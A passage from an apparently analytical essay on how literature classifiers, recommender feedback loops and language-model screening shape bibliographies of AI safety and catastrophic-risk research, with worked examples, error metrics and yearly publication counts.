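CSER calls TERRA a "recommender system", so research on shops and streaming services that recommend products or music may seem a closer comparison. These services learn from what people buy or play, which depends partly on what the services recommended. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this process and found that popular items became even more dominant and that the effect was generally stronger for users from the minority group. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that users' behaviour became more alike with each cycle of the loop.

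The most recent of these simulations, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), includes regular retraining and uses purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm. Simulated users sometimes chose from the recommendations and sometimes chose on their own. Among users compared at the end of the simulation, those who followed recommendations more often seemed to consume a wider variety of items. But when Barlacchi and colleagues tracked the same users over time, variety fell under every recommender they tested. A single comparison of a bibliography with and without its classifier could mislead in the same way.

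The simulated users account for some of this. Even when they chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items that were popular with everyone or that they had chosen before. The random papers on TERRA's website are a much stronger source of variety. People also use a music service to find what they like, and playing a song is a rough sign of that, whereas TERRA's assessors judge papers against written criteria and can mark a recommended paper irrelevant. Popular items become more popular when many people's choices add up in their favour. TERRA has only a weak equivalent of this, in that it ranks papers partly by their number of votes.

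Evidence from real services is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues describe some online experiments in which recommendations widened people's choices and others in which they narrowed them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, found only 24 papers that had tested a possible remedy for feedback-loop bias in a system that updated its model over more than one round.

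### Nobody seems to have measured the loop in literature screening

No published study appears to have followed a literature classifier through several rounds of retraining on its own selections and measured what it lost. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists areas where selective labels occur, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, lending, wildlife conservation and content moderation. The list, which the paper describes as incomplete, does not include literature screening.

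In the nearest study, *Can Machine Learning Support the Selection of Studies for Systematic Literature Review Updates?*, Costalonga, Felizardo and Napoleão (2025) reproduced the selection of papers for one update of a software engineering review. The machine-learning models reduced the work, but pairs of human reviewers came much closer to the final selection. Because the study covered only one update, there was no second round in which errors could build up.

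Jehn and colleagues provide a partial check on TERRA. They searched an open catalogue for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and found 3,437. The number of these documents per year rose similarly to the number of papers that people had tagged as relevant for TERRA. But the comparison covers only the number of papers, not their subjects, and both search phrases would also match TERRA's search. A type of paper that neither search retrieves would be missing from both counts.

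A direct test would take little work. The published updates cover 19 months, and a curve that Shackelford and colleagues fitted to their yearly search results gives about 630 papers for 2017, or roughly 50 a month. Someone could rerun the search for those 19 months, read all 950 or so abstracts without knowing which ones the network had selected, and compare the relevant papers with the 128 on the lists. At a minute per abstract, the reading would take about 16 hours. The comparison would show whether the network had favoured some types of risk over others. To show that retraining had caused any such bias, CSER would also need to run the original and the retrained network on the same papers.

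### Reading a random share of the rejects

The simplest way to weaken a feedback loop is to have people label a random share of the papers the classifier rejects. Unlike an audit, this adds the sampled papers to the next training set.

The table continues the example. It assumes 1,000 search results and the 24% precision of TERRA's high-recall setting, so the classifier selects about 340 papers and rejects about 660.

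| Share of rejects read | Extra abstracts | Unfamiliar share of new relevant labels | Chance of finding no unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7% | 100% |
| 5% | 33 | 8% | 49% |
| 25% | 165 | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 330 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| All | 660 | 20% | 0% |

A 5% sample does little in a small field, because about half the time it would contain none of the unfamiliar papers the classifier missed. A 25% sample would almost always contain at least one. Sampling requires reading about 37 abstracts for each relevant one found, compared with about four among the classifier's selections.

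Checking the papers its classifier rejects would take TERRA little time. At about 50 search results a month, the high-recall setting would reject fewer than 30. A random quarter of those would be seven abstracts. Reading all the rejected abstracts would take half an hour, so TERRA could have avoided the feedback loop from the start. Shackelford and colleagues expected machine learning to become less useful in the long run if many people shared the screening over many years, unless both recall and precision improved.

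ETO's safety classifier selects about 2% of AI research, so it rejected more than two million articles from 2018 to 2023. Reading 2,000 of them at random would probably turn up few relevant papers. ETO would do better to sample heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere, though a paper written entirely in new words could still score far below it and be missed.

Assessors also know that the network has predicted the emailed papers to be relevant, which may make them more likely to accept them. CSER could include the randomly chosen rejects in the same monthly email without marking them. Assessors would then judge both groups in the same way, and CSER could compare how often they accept each.

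Jehn and colleagues did something similar by hand. Their clustering method discarded documents that shared no references with the main group. They looked through the discarded documents and restored a few they considered important.

### Recording how each label arose

Random reading is much more useful if the team records which labels came from it. In the worked round, the random quarter raised the unfamiliar share to 11%. Each paper in that quarter represents four rejected papers, so the team can count it four times in training. This gives 76 + 4 × 1 = 80 familiar papers and 6 + 4 × 3.5 = 20 unfamiliar ones, which restores the correct share of 20%. The correction is right only on average, and a mistaken label in the sample would also count four times.

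Ensign and colleagues corrected the policing model on the same principle. They discarded a larger share of the crimes discovered in neighbourhoods where officers were more likely to be, and the simulated patrols then settled near the true crime rates. A young field has too few labels to throw any away, so weighting them is the better choice for a bibliography.

A useful record would have a few extra columns for each label:

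- how the paper reached the assessor: random order, the classifier's selection, a reader's suggestion or a citation
- for a random paper, the chance it had of being chosen
- the classifier's version and the score it gave
- the date, the assessor and the version of the inclusion criteria

With these, a team can measure recall only on random papers and avoid the inflated 90% in the example. It can also check whether the classifier's selections and the random papers differ by type of risk. Teams need to start early, because it is hard to work out later where a label came from. For TERRA, the published monthly lists would at least identify 128 papers that the network selected.

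Corrections to the labels also need to be recorded. CSER found that assessors could be too permissive, especially at first, so it clarified the criteria and removed some false positives from the database by hand. This may well have improved the labels, but assessors disagreed most about the less distinctive risks, so papers on system failure or war could have been more likely to be removed than papers on biotechnology. If CSER kept a list of the removed papers, it could check whether this happened.

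Neither remedy deals with changes in the assessors. Pagan and colleagues describe a separate loop in which a system's recommendations change people's opinions, as a news feed can. Someone who reads TERRA's monthly list for years may come to think of the field as whatever the list contains, and may then reject an unfamiliar paper in a random sample. A team could test for this by giving the same random papers to long-standing assessors and to researchers who have never seen the list.

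## Language models that screen from written criteria

TERRA's network learned from thousands of volunteers' judgements, and ETO's classifier from rules that its staff had tested on hand-labelled papers. A large language model can screen papers without labels for the topic. Someone writes a prompt with the inclusion criteria and an instruction to answer "include" or "exclude". A program sends the prompt to the model with each paper's title and abstract and records the answer. Researchers call the method zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled examples.

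Written criteria affect a trained classifier only through the people who applied them. A language model receives the criteria as input in its prompt, and its weights, trained on general text, stay the same for every topic. Its selections don't become training labels unless a team decides to use them that way, so the loop that could form in TERRA doesn't arise by default, though old decisions can still influence its selections in other ways.

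### Georgetown's two prompts

In 2024 CSET used this method to find research on developing language models and on designing and making chips. Aiken and colleagues describe two prompts for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. With the first, the model summarises the paper's motivation, problem and methods in one sentence. With the second, it uses that summary to classify the paper as relevant to language-model development, to chips, or to neither. Summarising first should help with papers that mention language models only in passing, but anything the summary leaves out can't affect the decision.

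CSET's staff labelled a small set of papers while developing the prompts, then a larger random sample to evaluate them. For cybersecurity, a third subject, they trained a classifier on the subject tags of arXiv papers.

| Subject | Method | Precision | Recall | Papers found since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Prompts | 0.88 | 1.0 | 58,764 |
| Chips | Prompts | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1,198,381 |
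| Cybersecurity | Trained classifier | 0.80 | 0.75 | 507,828 |

The subjects differ in difficulty, so the table can't show which method is better. But the prompts did about as well as the trained classifier with far less labelling, and about as well as ETO's safety classifier, which had 73% precision and 80% recall.

The perfect recall on papers about language models is uncertain because Aiken and colleagues don't report how many relevant papers the sample contained. If it contained 30, the prompts could have found all of them even with a true recall of about 90%. For papers about chips, the figures imply that the prompts missed roughly 380,000 relevant ones.

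Old labels still limit which papers can be counted when a language model screens from a written prompt. ETO counts a paper as language-model or AI safety research only if its general AI classifier, trained on arXiv tags, has already accepted the paper. A paper can count as chip research only if chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science is among its three highest-scoring subjects. It must also have an English title or abstract, and 51% of the articles in the corpus have no abstract in any language.

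### How many relevant papers the models lose

The best results, and much of the evidence, come from medicine. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* tested four models on five clinical questions and found recall between 85% and 94%, with a plausible range of 67% to 94% for the lowest figure. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports that small models achieved perfect recall but low precision with prompts designed to maximise recall. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 34 studies of literature search and screening with language models and found them concentrated in biomedical and clinical subjects.

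Results are much worse in software engineering. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared models' decisions with those of the original reviewers on the 34,528 papers in SESR-Eval, the collection of 24 reviews mentioned earlier. Nine models each missed between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers. The share missed varied more between reviews, from 18% to 85% when averaged over the models.

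Huotala and colleagues also ran eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of 1,726 of these papers. The newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for seven older ones. They selected fewer papers, and 64% of their selections were correct, up from 58%, so they seem stricter. Most of them ran at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have appeared since.

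Part of the gap between the two fields may come from how the studies defined a relevant paper. The four-model medical study counted a paper as relevant only if the original review included it after a full reading. Huotala and colleagues used decisions made from titles and abstracts, a stage at which reviewers keep many papers that they later drop. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, describe an earlier test in which ChatGPT wrongly rejected 51 papers from two software engineering reviews. Only six of the 51 were in the reviews' final selections. A model can therefore miss a large share of the papers that reviewers kept at the first stage but a much smaller share of those they finally included.

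### Why accuracy is a misleading score

Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 studies of language-model screening. Seventeen reported accuracy, the share of all papers classified correctly, which is a poor measure when few papers are relevant. The team recalculated the results for one software engineering review in which 515 of 9,695 papers were relevant.

| Model | Accuracy | Relevant papers lost | Papers selected | MCC | Weighted MCC |
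|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 63.3% | 402 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 43.9% | 620 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 5.8% | 2,228 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

A program that rejected every paper would have an accuracy of 94.7%, higher than any of these models.

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the model's decisions follow the human ones. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement:

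MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FN* count the relevant papers that the model accepted and rejected, and *FP* and *TN* count the irrelevant papers it accepted and rejected. MCC treats both kinds of error alike, so Madeyski and colleagues propose multiplying *TP* and *FN* by ten, because losing a relevant paper does more harm than reading an irrelevant one. GPT-4o wins on the weighted score because it loses only 30 relevant papers, though it leaves people 2,228 papers to read. They admit they have no independent basis for the factor of ten. But in this collection of reviews, whenever the two scores gave different winners, a factor of seven was enough to change the winner.

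Five of the 29 studies claimed to save work, but none of the five accounted for the consequences of missed papers. Only seven of the 29 published all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) that readers need to calculate scores themselves.

### What human screeners miss

All these scores are computed as if the human decisions were correct. Madeyski and colleagues call for data on how many relevant papers two competent reviewers miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) provides some. The review covered the social meaning of gaze, which different disciplines describe in different words, so it resembles a young field more closely than a drug trial does.

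The lead reviewer screened 1,131 records, and four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also screened all of them, in seven runs. The team then obtained the full text of almost every paper selected by the lead reviewer, the assistants or either of two designated model runs, and judged 316 papers eligible.

| Screened by | Eligible papers found | Share of records kept for full reading |
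|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 262 (82.9%) | 42% |
| Four assistants | 260 (82.3%) | about 45% |
| GPT-5.4, in batches of about 100 | 261 (82.6%) | about 45% |
| Lead reviewer or assistants | 310 (98.1%) | 57% |
| Lead reviewer or GPT-5.4 | 307 (97.2%) | 57% |

The lead reviewer's screening and the assistants' screening each missed about 17% or 18% of the eligible papers, well above the 10% estimate from the health review cited earlier. The two screenings agreed on 73% of records, with a kappa of 0.45, close to the figures for ETO's annotators. GPT-5.4 did as well as either, and adding its decisions to the lead reviewer's helped almost as much as adding the assistants'.

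These recall figures are probably a little too high, because a paper that all four screenings missed never got a full reading and so isn't among the 316. This is a form of the verification bias described earlier. A later GPT-5.4 run selected 13 of the 209 records that all four had rejected, and when the team reread those 13, it could not rule out two. The lead reviewer had also removed 4,160 records by title alone before the test began, and nobody checked those decisions.

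The lead reviewer and the assistants found 212 of the same papers, so the mark-and-recapture method described earlier gives an estimate of 262 × 260 / 212, or about 321 eligible papers. If that is right, the two human screenings together found about 96% of them. The method gives far too low an estimate for two identically configured GPT-5.4 runs, which found 261 and 262 papers, with 247 in common. It puts the total at 277, but at least 316 eligible papers existed. The two runs mostly missed the same papers, so a second run is a poor check on the first.

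A benchmark built on one person's labels would penalise a model for finding the 17% or so that the person missed.

### Wording, set-up and chance

Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, tested 515 prompts on three open models and four medical reviews. Average recall was 84%, but individual prompts ranged from 36% to 99%. The most permissive prompt let through about 95% of the irrelevant papers. Wording therefore works somewhat like a threshold, but one that can't be set to a chosen value in advance. Including the review's selection criteria improved F1 by about eight percentage points, but recall tended to be higher with short prompts that gave less information about the review. Detailed criteria seem to have made these models more selective, which could make them more likely to reject unfamiliar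 papers.

Huotala and colleagues tried to improve the criteria. For seven of the reviews on which the models did worst, they spelled out abbreviations, split long criteria into parts, turned negative rules into positive ones and removed rules that nobody can check from an abstract, such as the year of publication. The models still missed an average of 83% of the relevant papers, down from 88%. The criteria may have left out things the original reviewers understood but didn't write down, or the abstracts may not have contained enough information.

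Recall also depends on how many records the model receives at once. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records in one file, it found 67% of the eligible papers, compared with 83% in batches of about 100. Even with the same prompt, model and batches, two runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible, though their recall was nearly identical.

### Does a prompt escape the old labels?

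A boundary is much easier to move when it is written in a prompt. To admit research agendas, for example, ETO would have to change its rules, generate new labels and retrain its classifier, whereas someone using a prompt could delete one line. Huotala and colleagues paid between about 0.1 and 4 cents to screen each abstract, depending on the model. At those prices, running a new prompt over the two million or so AI papers published from 2018 to 2023 would cost roughly $2,000 to $80,000, and a program that sent about 400 papers at a time could finish in about a day.

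A language model also doesn't need labelled examples that contain a paper's vocabulary. That should help with unfamiliar papers, but none of these evaluations appears to report recall on such papers separately. Low agreement with old labels is also hard to interpret, because a model that correctly applies a revised definition should disagree with some of those labels.

Written criteria also fix a boundary. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used a prompt to separate review papers from other research after arXiv stopped accepting unpublished reviews, surveys and position papers in computer science. The classifier reached an F1 score of 92% on hand-labelled papers. They point out that any such classifier imposes the categories of one research culture on papers from others. Theirs marked 49% of papers in Computers and Society as reviews, but only 2% in computer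 vision. Applying the same rule to every subfield could therefore remove half the papers in one and very few in another. If people from one school of thought wrote the criteria for a bibliography of AI safety, a language model would apply that school's view to every paper.

The model learned the meanings of the words in the criteria from older text. Huotala and colleagues give the example of "CI", which can mean either continuous integration (a way of building software) or confidence interval. A longer definition solves that problem. It helps less with a word whose meaning is shifting, because the definition also uses words the model learned from older text. A model trained in 2026 will at least have learned from more recent usage than a classifier built in 2023.

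Models from different companies also tend to make the same decisions. Huotala and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Much of this agreement comes from irrelevant papers that every model rejects. But in one review, the models agreed almost perfectly (0.97) on whether a paper was about the quality of code comments, and they missed 73% of the relevant papers, though other criteria may explain some of the misses. Two teams that train classifiers on their own labels will probably miss different papers, but two teams that use language models may miss the same ones, even if they write their prompts separately and use models from different companies.

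Past labels can still influence screening if teams use them to develop their prompts, as CSET did with a small labelled set. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a living medical review in which refined GPT-4o prompts found every study that the reviewers finally included. If a team uses labels only to choose the best of ten wordings, very little of the old boundary can pass into the prompt, but more does if the team rewrites the criteria after reading each error. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, argued that prompting alone may give a model too little context. They retrained a small model on human ratings from a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. The model then found 91% of the relevant papers in the full dataset, though that dataset apparently included papers it had trained on, which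 would inflate the result. A model trained this way can freeze a boundary just as any other trained classifier can.

A prompt also can't supply information that is missing from the title and abstract. For example, a paper may use an established term in a new sense and explain this only in its introduction. Trained classifiers and people who screen abstracts have the same problem, though a person who knows the authors' other work may guess what they mean. The model could read the full text, but this costs more and isn't possible for papers behind a paywall.

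Keyword searches usually select the records that a language model then screens, and those searches use older vocabulary. To avoid this, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, tested having a language model assess the records in a medical database directly instead of using a standard search filter. They looked for randomised controlled trials, whose definition is far more settled than that of AI safety.

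### Topics newer than the model

The most useful test for a young field would use a topic that arose after the model's training ended, but no published evaluation appears to have done this. Of the 29 studies that Madeyski and colleagues examined, nine were prospective, and only one of the others reported using data published after its model's release. Both precautions are meant to keep models from having already seen the answers.

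Adam and colleagues took the same precaution by choosing reviews published after their models' training had ended, so the models could not have learned from the published reviews which papers were selected. But the reviews covered psychiatry, endocrinology, children's lung medicine and orthodontics, and many of the papers they screened were probably old enough to be in the training data. The 84% average recall therefore applies to new reviews of established subjects.

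New terms join the MeSH vocabulary each year with short definitions. Researchers could use them to test directly how much a written definition can make up for a model's lack of exposure to a new idea. They could ask a model trained before a particular revision to find the articles that curators later tagged with one of the new terms, giving it the definition in half of the runs and only the term in the other half. They could then compare recall between the two halves.

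### Keeping versions of the criteria

Moghaddam and Alipour want each review's protocol to include an appendix recording the model and its version, the prompt, the type of input and the plan for checking the results. Figalová and colleagues' results show that the appendix should also record the size of the batches. Even a full record may not allow an exact rerun, because a company can change a model it hosts without announcing it. A team that stores its own copy of an open model avoids this problem. Yamoah and colleagues' small model gave identical answers every time they ran it.

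When a team changes its criteria, it should run the old and new versions on the same papers. In Figalová and colleagues' test, the decision changed for 8% of records between two runs with identical instructions, so a team that ran each version once could mistake random variation for an effect of the new wording. Running each version several times would identify the papers whose decisions consistently differ between versions. People could then read those papers and decide whether the new boundary is the one they intended.

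## Horizon scanning, publication counts and the movement of field boundaries

Before a model can screen papers on a topic, someone has to describe the topic in labels or a prompt. Horizon scanners look for topics that nobody has described yet. They can watch for fast-growing groups of papers, look for papers that fit no existing subject, or ask experts what they expect. Other researchers count a field's papers each year, and these counts are the main evidence on whether the boundaries of AI safety and existential-risk research have moved.

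### Growth in citation clusters

The Map of Science, a public tool, sorts research into groups without starting from a list of topics. According to ETO's documentation, its staff begin with more than 287 million articles and link those that cite each other or have similar titles and abstracts. The Leiden algorithm then tries many ways of grouping the articles and keeps the one with the highest modularity, meaning many links within groups and few between them. This produces nearly 92,000 clusters. A language model writes each cluster's title afterwards, so a topic doesn't need a name to get a cluster.

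A group of articles needs to be fairly large and well connected to remain a separate cluster. ETO deletes every cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moves each article to the remaining cluster it has the strongest links to. It also runs the algorithm five times and ignores citations between articles that share a cluster in fewer than three of the runs. Articles that sit between two established groups are the most likely to lose links this way.

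The documentation also states that only articles more than 1,000 days old are used to form the clusters, and that the rest are added later. This may be a mistake, since it would leave out the newest research. If it is correct, a topic that began after about autumn 2022 could not have formed a cluster when ETO last redrew the clusters in summer 2025.

ETO redraws its clusters infrequently, and between redraws it assigns each new article to the cluster the article cites most, without adding clusters. CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) dates the tool's launch to October 2021 and its update to December 2023. The next redraw came about a year and a half after that.

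ETO also forecasts which clusters will show "extreme growth", defined as at least 8% a year for three years. The forecast uses the age of a cluster's articles and of the citations to them, the share of its articles in top journals and conferences, and its past growth. About 5% of clusters currently qualify. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* gives the example of a cluster on privacy in federated learning (training a shared model without pooling the data), which had 5,020 papers from the previous five years.

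A new topic can grow quickly inside a slow-growing cluster. Suppose a cluster produces 200 articles a year, and a new topic then adds 5 in the first year, 15 in the second and 40 in the third. If the older work stays at 200, the cluster reaches 240 in the third year, which is growth of about 6% a year and below the threshold. If the cluster had started at 60 articles a year, the same topic would have made it grow by about 19% a year.

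Even then, the cluster's title would probably describe the older work, because the language model writes it from the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central articles. A scanner would have to open the cluster and read its newest papers to notice the new topic.

An earlier test of this kind of forecast covered hundreds of thousands of predictions, which met the benchmarks of a US intelligence research programme in six of nine major fields of science. This is good evidence that people can predict the growth of existing clusters, but the test did not include topics without a cluster.

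Redrawing the clusters can let new topics appear, but it makes them hard to recognise as new. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the 2025 clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the previous ones, so readers cannot simply look up which clusters have split or appeared. Small (2006), in *Tracking and predicting growth areas in science*, used overlapping periods (1996–2001, 1997–2002 and 1998–2003). Neighbouring periods share five of their six years, so most clusters should have a counterpart in the period before, and a cluster without one is a candidate for a new area.

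Small used co-citation, which links two papers when later papers cite them together. Co-citation can pick up much smaller topics than ETO's method. In Clarivate's *Research Fronts*, a cluster can consist of just two papers. If *c*_A and *c*_B are the numbers of citations to papers A and B, and *c*_AB is the number of papers that cite both, the strength of the link is

*c*_AB / √(*c*_A × *c*_B)

Clarivate requires *c*_AB to be at least 2 and the strength to be at least 0.1. Two papers with ten citations each, two of which are shared, have a strength of 0.2 and form a pair. With 50 citations each and two shared, their strength is 0.04, which is too low to form a pair. The formula therefore favors little-cited papers, which suits new topics, but a pair can form only after two later papers have cited both.

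The method then joins any pairs that have a paper in common, so a new topic can be absorbed into an older cluster through a single shared paper. Very small clusters are also more likely to be accidents. Someone scanning for new catastrophic risks might accept many false alarms to catch one real topic early, but someone mapping all of science would not.

### Scoring papers against a fixed list

Other tools start from a list of subjects and work out which ones each paper matches. Aiken and colleagues scored about 207 million publications against 1,108 fields. For each field, they made an embedding from the text of its Wikipedia page and the academic sources the page cites, then measured how similar it was to each publication's embedding. They assigned each publication its three highest-scoring fields at each level of the list.

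A paper on a topic with no name also gets its three nearest fields, even if none is a good match. Aiken and colleagues chose the narrower fields with experts, which keeps the list relevant to emerging technologies but limits it to fields that someone already considered worth including. Most of these fields had a Wikipedia page, and for the others the team used sections of related pages.

OpenAlex, a free index of research that many bibliometric studies use, has a list of 4,516 topics. The list comes from a classification by researchers at Leiden University, who grouped papers by their citations. *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex* describes 4,521 clusters at the finest level, with each paper in only one. A language model named the clusters. OpenAlex (2023) announced that in early 2024 the topics would replace an older vocabulary based on Wikipedia.

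According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, a new classifier began assigning papers to topics in October 2026, but the list of topics stayed the same, as did their names, descriptions and places in the hierarchy. The classifier is a language model trained on two million works that another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, had labelled with topics from the list. OpenAlex's documentation describes no procedure for adding a topic.

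The new classifier seems much better at matching the text of a paper. On a random sample, it agreed with the choice two AI judges made from the title and abstract 81.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the old classifier. That test favours the new one, because the old one was trained to predict a paper's citation cluster. On arXiv papers, the new classifier's broad field matched the authors' chosen category 83% of the time, up from 75%. It also ignores citations, so it can handle newly published papers.

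Even a more accurate classifier has to place a paper on an unlisted topic under a listed one, unless it declares the paper unclassifiable, which happens mostly when there is too little text. The classifier's confidence scores could be more useful for finding such papers. The score is at least 90% for about 64% of works, and papers on unlisted topics should be more common among the rest, as should papers that span two subjects. OpenAlex publishes the scores, so anyone could collect recent low-scoring computer science papers and group them by similarity to look for new topics.

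The computing needed to update the list is a small burden compared with the disruption to users. Leiden Madtrics' *An open approach for classifying research publications* reports that building the original classification took about 70 hours on one computer with 200 GB of memory. OpenAlex measures a paper's citation impact against others in its subfield, and when the classifier changed in October, those scores changed for most works. OpenAlex keeps a frozen copy of the old assignments so that people can reproduce earlier reports, and it could do the same if it changed the list.

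### Papers that fit nowhere

Novelty detection programs look for papers unlike any in the existing categories. This is the most direct way to find an unnamed topic, but it can flag bad work as well as unfamiliar work, a problem arXiv came across by accident.

*Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) studied how arXiv sorts its submissions, mainly through interviews with its founder, Paul Ginsparg, and five of its volunteer moderators. At the time, fewer than six full-time staff handled about 100,000 submissions a year. A subject classifier applied naive Bayes to each paper's technical words, multiplying the words' frequencies in a category.

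Suppose "black hole" makes up 1% of the technical words in astrophysics papers and 0.01% in database papers, and "query" has the opposite frequencies. A paper that uses "black hole" twice scores 0.01 × 0.01 for astrophysics and 0.0001 × 0.0001 for databases, so its astrophysics score is 10,000 times higher. A paper that uses each term once scores 0.01 × 0.0001 for both fields, so the scores are tied and give no basis for classifying it.

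Ginsparg built the classifier to save moderators time. He noticed that the papers it couldn't place were often ones that physicists regard as fringe, and came to call the classifier "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". A second filter examined style using only the most common words in the language, such as "the" and "of", which people trained in a discipline use at different rates from people who are not. Ginsparg also said that papers combining subjects from different fields could be flagged, and a young field may contain many such papers.

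Moderators could accept a flagged paper, move it, reject it, or send it to the "general physics" category. arXiv's website did not describe this category as inferior, but physicists widely regarded it as a place for crackpots. Reyes-Galindo describes a paper that ended up there after a researcher at a well-accredited institution used atypical mathematics in it. A scientist who knew the techniques did not think the author was a crank, but said the diagrams would make physicists suspicious.

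Reyes-Galindo interprets this as what Gieryn called expulsion, a form of boundary-work in which insiders keep rivals out of an authoritative space. In practice, a paper judged to be of interest to no existing community was also judged to be poor. Moderators' decisions were also used to update the filters, creating a feedback loop like the one that could form around TERRA.

The study shows that such a loop can arise in a major archive, but not how much good work was lost. Moderators had instructions to accept papers when in doubt, and fewer than 1% of physics submissions were rejected outright between July 2014 and June 2015. Reyes-Galindo left open whether the classifier's output influenced the moderators, who doubted that it did. No one compared the flagged papers with later judgements of their merit.

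arXiv also had a way to change its list of subjects. In its early years, someone who proposed a new subject area became its moderator, as happened with algebraic geometry in 1992. A group of researchers could therefore get their own category by asking, before any algorithm had recognised them.

A horizon scanner could use arXiv's signal in the opposite way, by first reading the papers that fit no category. There would be many to read. Karimov and colleagues, for example, could not group 42% of the contributions at a recent language-processing conference. Grouping such papers by similarity would help distinguish twenty related papers from twenty unrelated ones.

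A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suggested similarly clustering that database's papers by their embeddings and having a language model describe each cluster, instead of sorting the papers into preset categories. This could reveal an unnamed subfield among the accepted papers but not among the rejected ones. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to pick out AI safety papers from arXiv each day, has the same limit. It ranks each week's best papers partly by novelty, but only after the model has accepted them as safety research.

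### Expert panels

People can name a topic before anyone has published on it. *A list of lists of large catastrophes* describes how Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) tried to list every future threat that societies could face, using 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts. Jehn and colleagues also cite a 2024 horizon scan by Dal Prá and colleagues that looked for underexplored catastrophic risks.

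Experts also miss some kinds of work. When Arb Research compiled a map of AI safety research agendas in 2025, it tried to include early-stage work that is hard to describe, but it concedes that it generally failed and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". It used only public information and asked readers to report omissions.

Panels often read documents that a machine search has found. If a classifier like TERRA's selects them, the panel starts without the documents it misses, and experts may take the list as a fair picture of the field. Organisers could ask each member to nominate topics before showing anyone the search results, then test the search by checking which nominations it missed.

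### Has the boundary of AI safety moved?

The fullest yearly figures come from the July 2026 count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, mentioned earlier.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
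| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The mix of subjects changed too. Adversarial robustness, the defence of models against deliberately misleading inputs, was the largest of 17 subdomains from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, overtook it in 2023. Research on monitoring, on tests for dangerous capabilities, and on scheming and deception grew from almost nothing to between 34 and 55 papers each over the whole period.

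The safety papers in the count were also checked for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text could be obtained had one. An estimated 10% of organisational links were missed, which would raise the figure only to about 17%. Newer organisations may also be missing from the list, which would make their papers look like the work of outsiders. Still, most of the growth seems to come from researchers with no tie to the organisations that had shaped the field.

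This is strong evidence that AI safety research has changed. It is weaker evidence about whether the field's boundary has moved, because the count applies one set of definitions from 2026 to every year. The count measures how much research has moved into a fixed area, and it would give the same kind of result whether people's idea of that area had changed greatly or not at all.

A 2026 rubric hides at least three kinds of change. Papers that many people regarded as safety research in 2019 don't count if the rubric now puts them in another class, as it does with work on fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Early papers on what is now called scheming may have used words that the model did not connect with it, so the subdomain could look newer than it is. The model also assigns papers on a topic that had no name in 2026 to the nearest subdomain or leaves them out of the count.

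Conferences also lag behind the rest of the field. The count included only nine papers on AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm), five on model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) and two on AI welfare. Much of this work appears as preprints, reports and forum posts, which the count did not cover.

Someone could test directly whether the boundary has moved by writing a second rubric from pre-2019 documents and running it on the same papers. Classifying all 55,794 abstracts again would cost about $60 to $2,200 at the prices Huotala and colleagues paid. Papers that only one rubric accepted would show where the boundary had moved, though a model trained in 2026 might interpret the old definitions in a modern way.

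### ETO's counts

ETO's figures look quite different. In *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO estimates that about 30,000 articles were published from 2017 to 2022, with output growing 315% over the period. The next edition estimates about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. In both editions, safety makes up about 2% of AI research. At the conferences, safety's share rose fivefold between 2019 and 2023 but averaged about 1% over those years.

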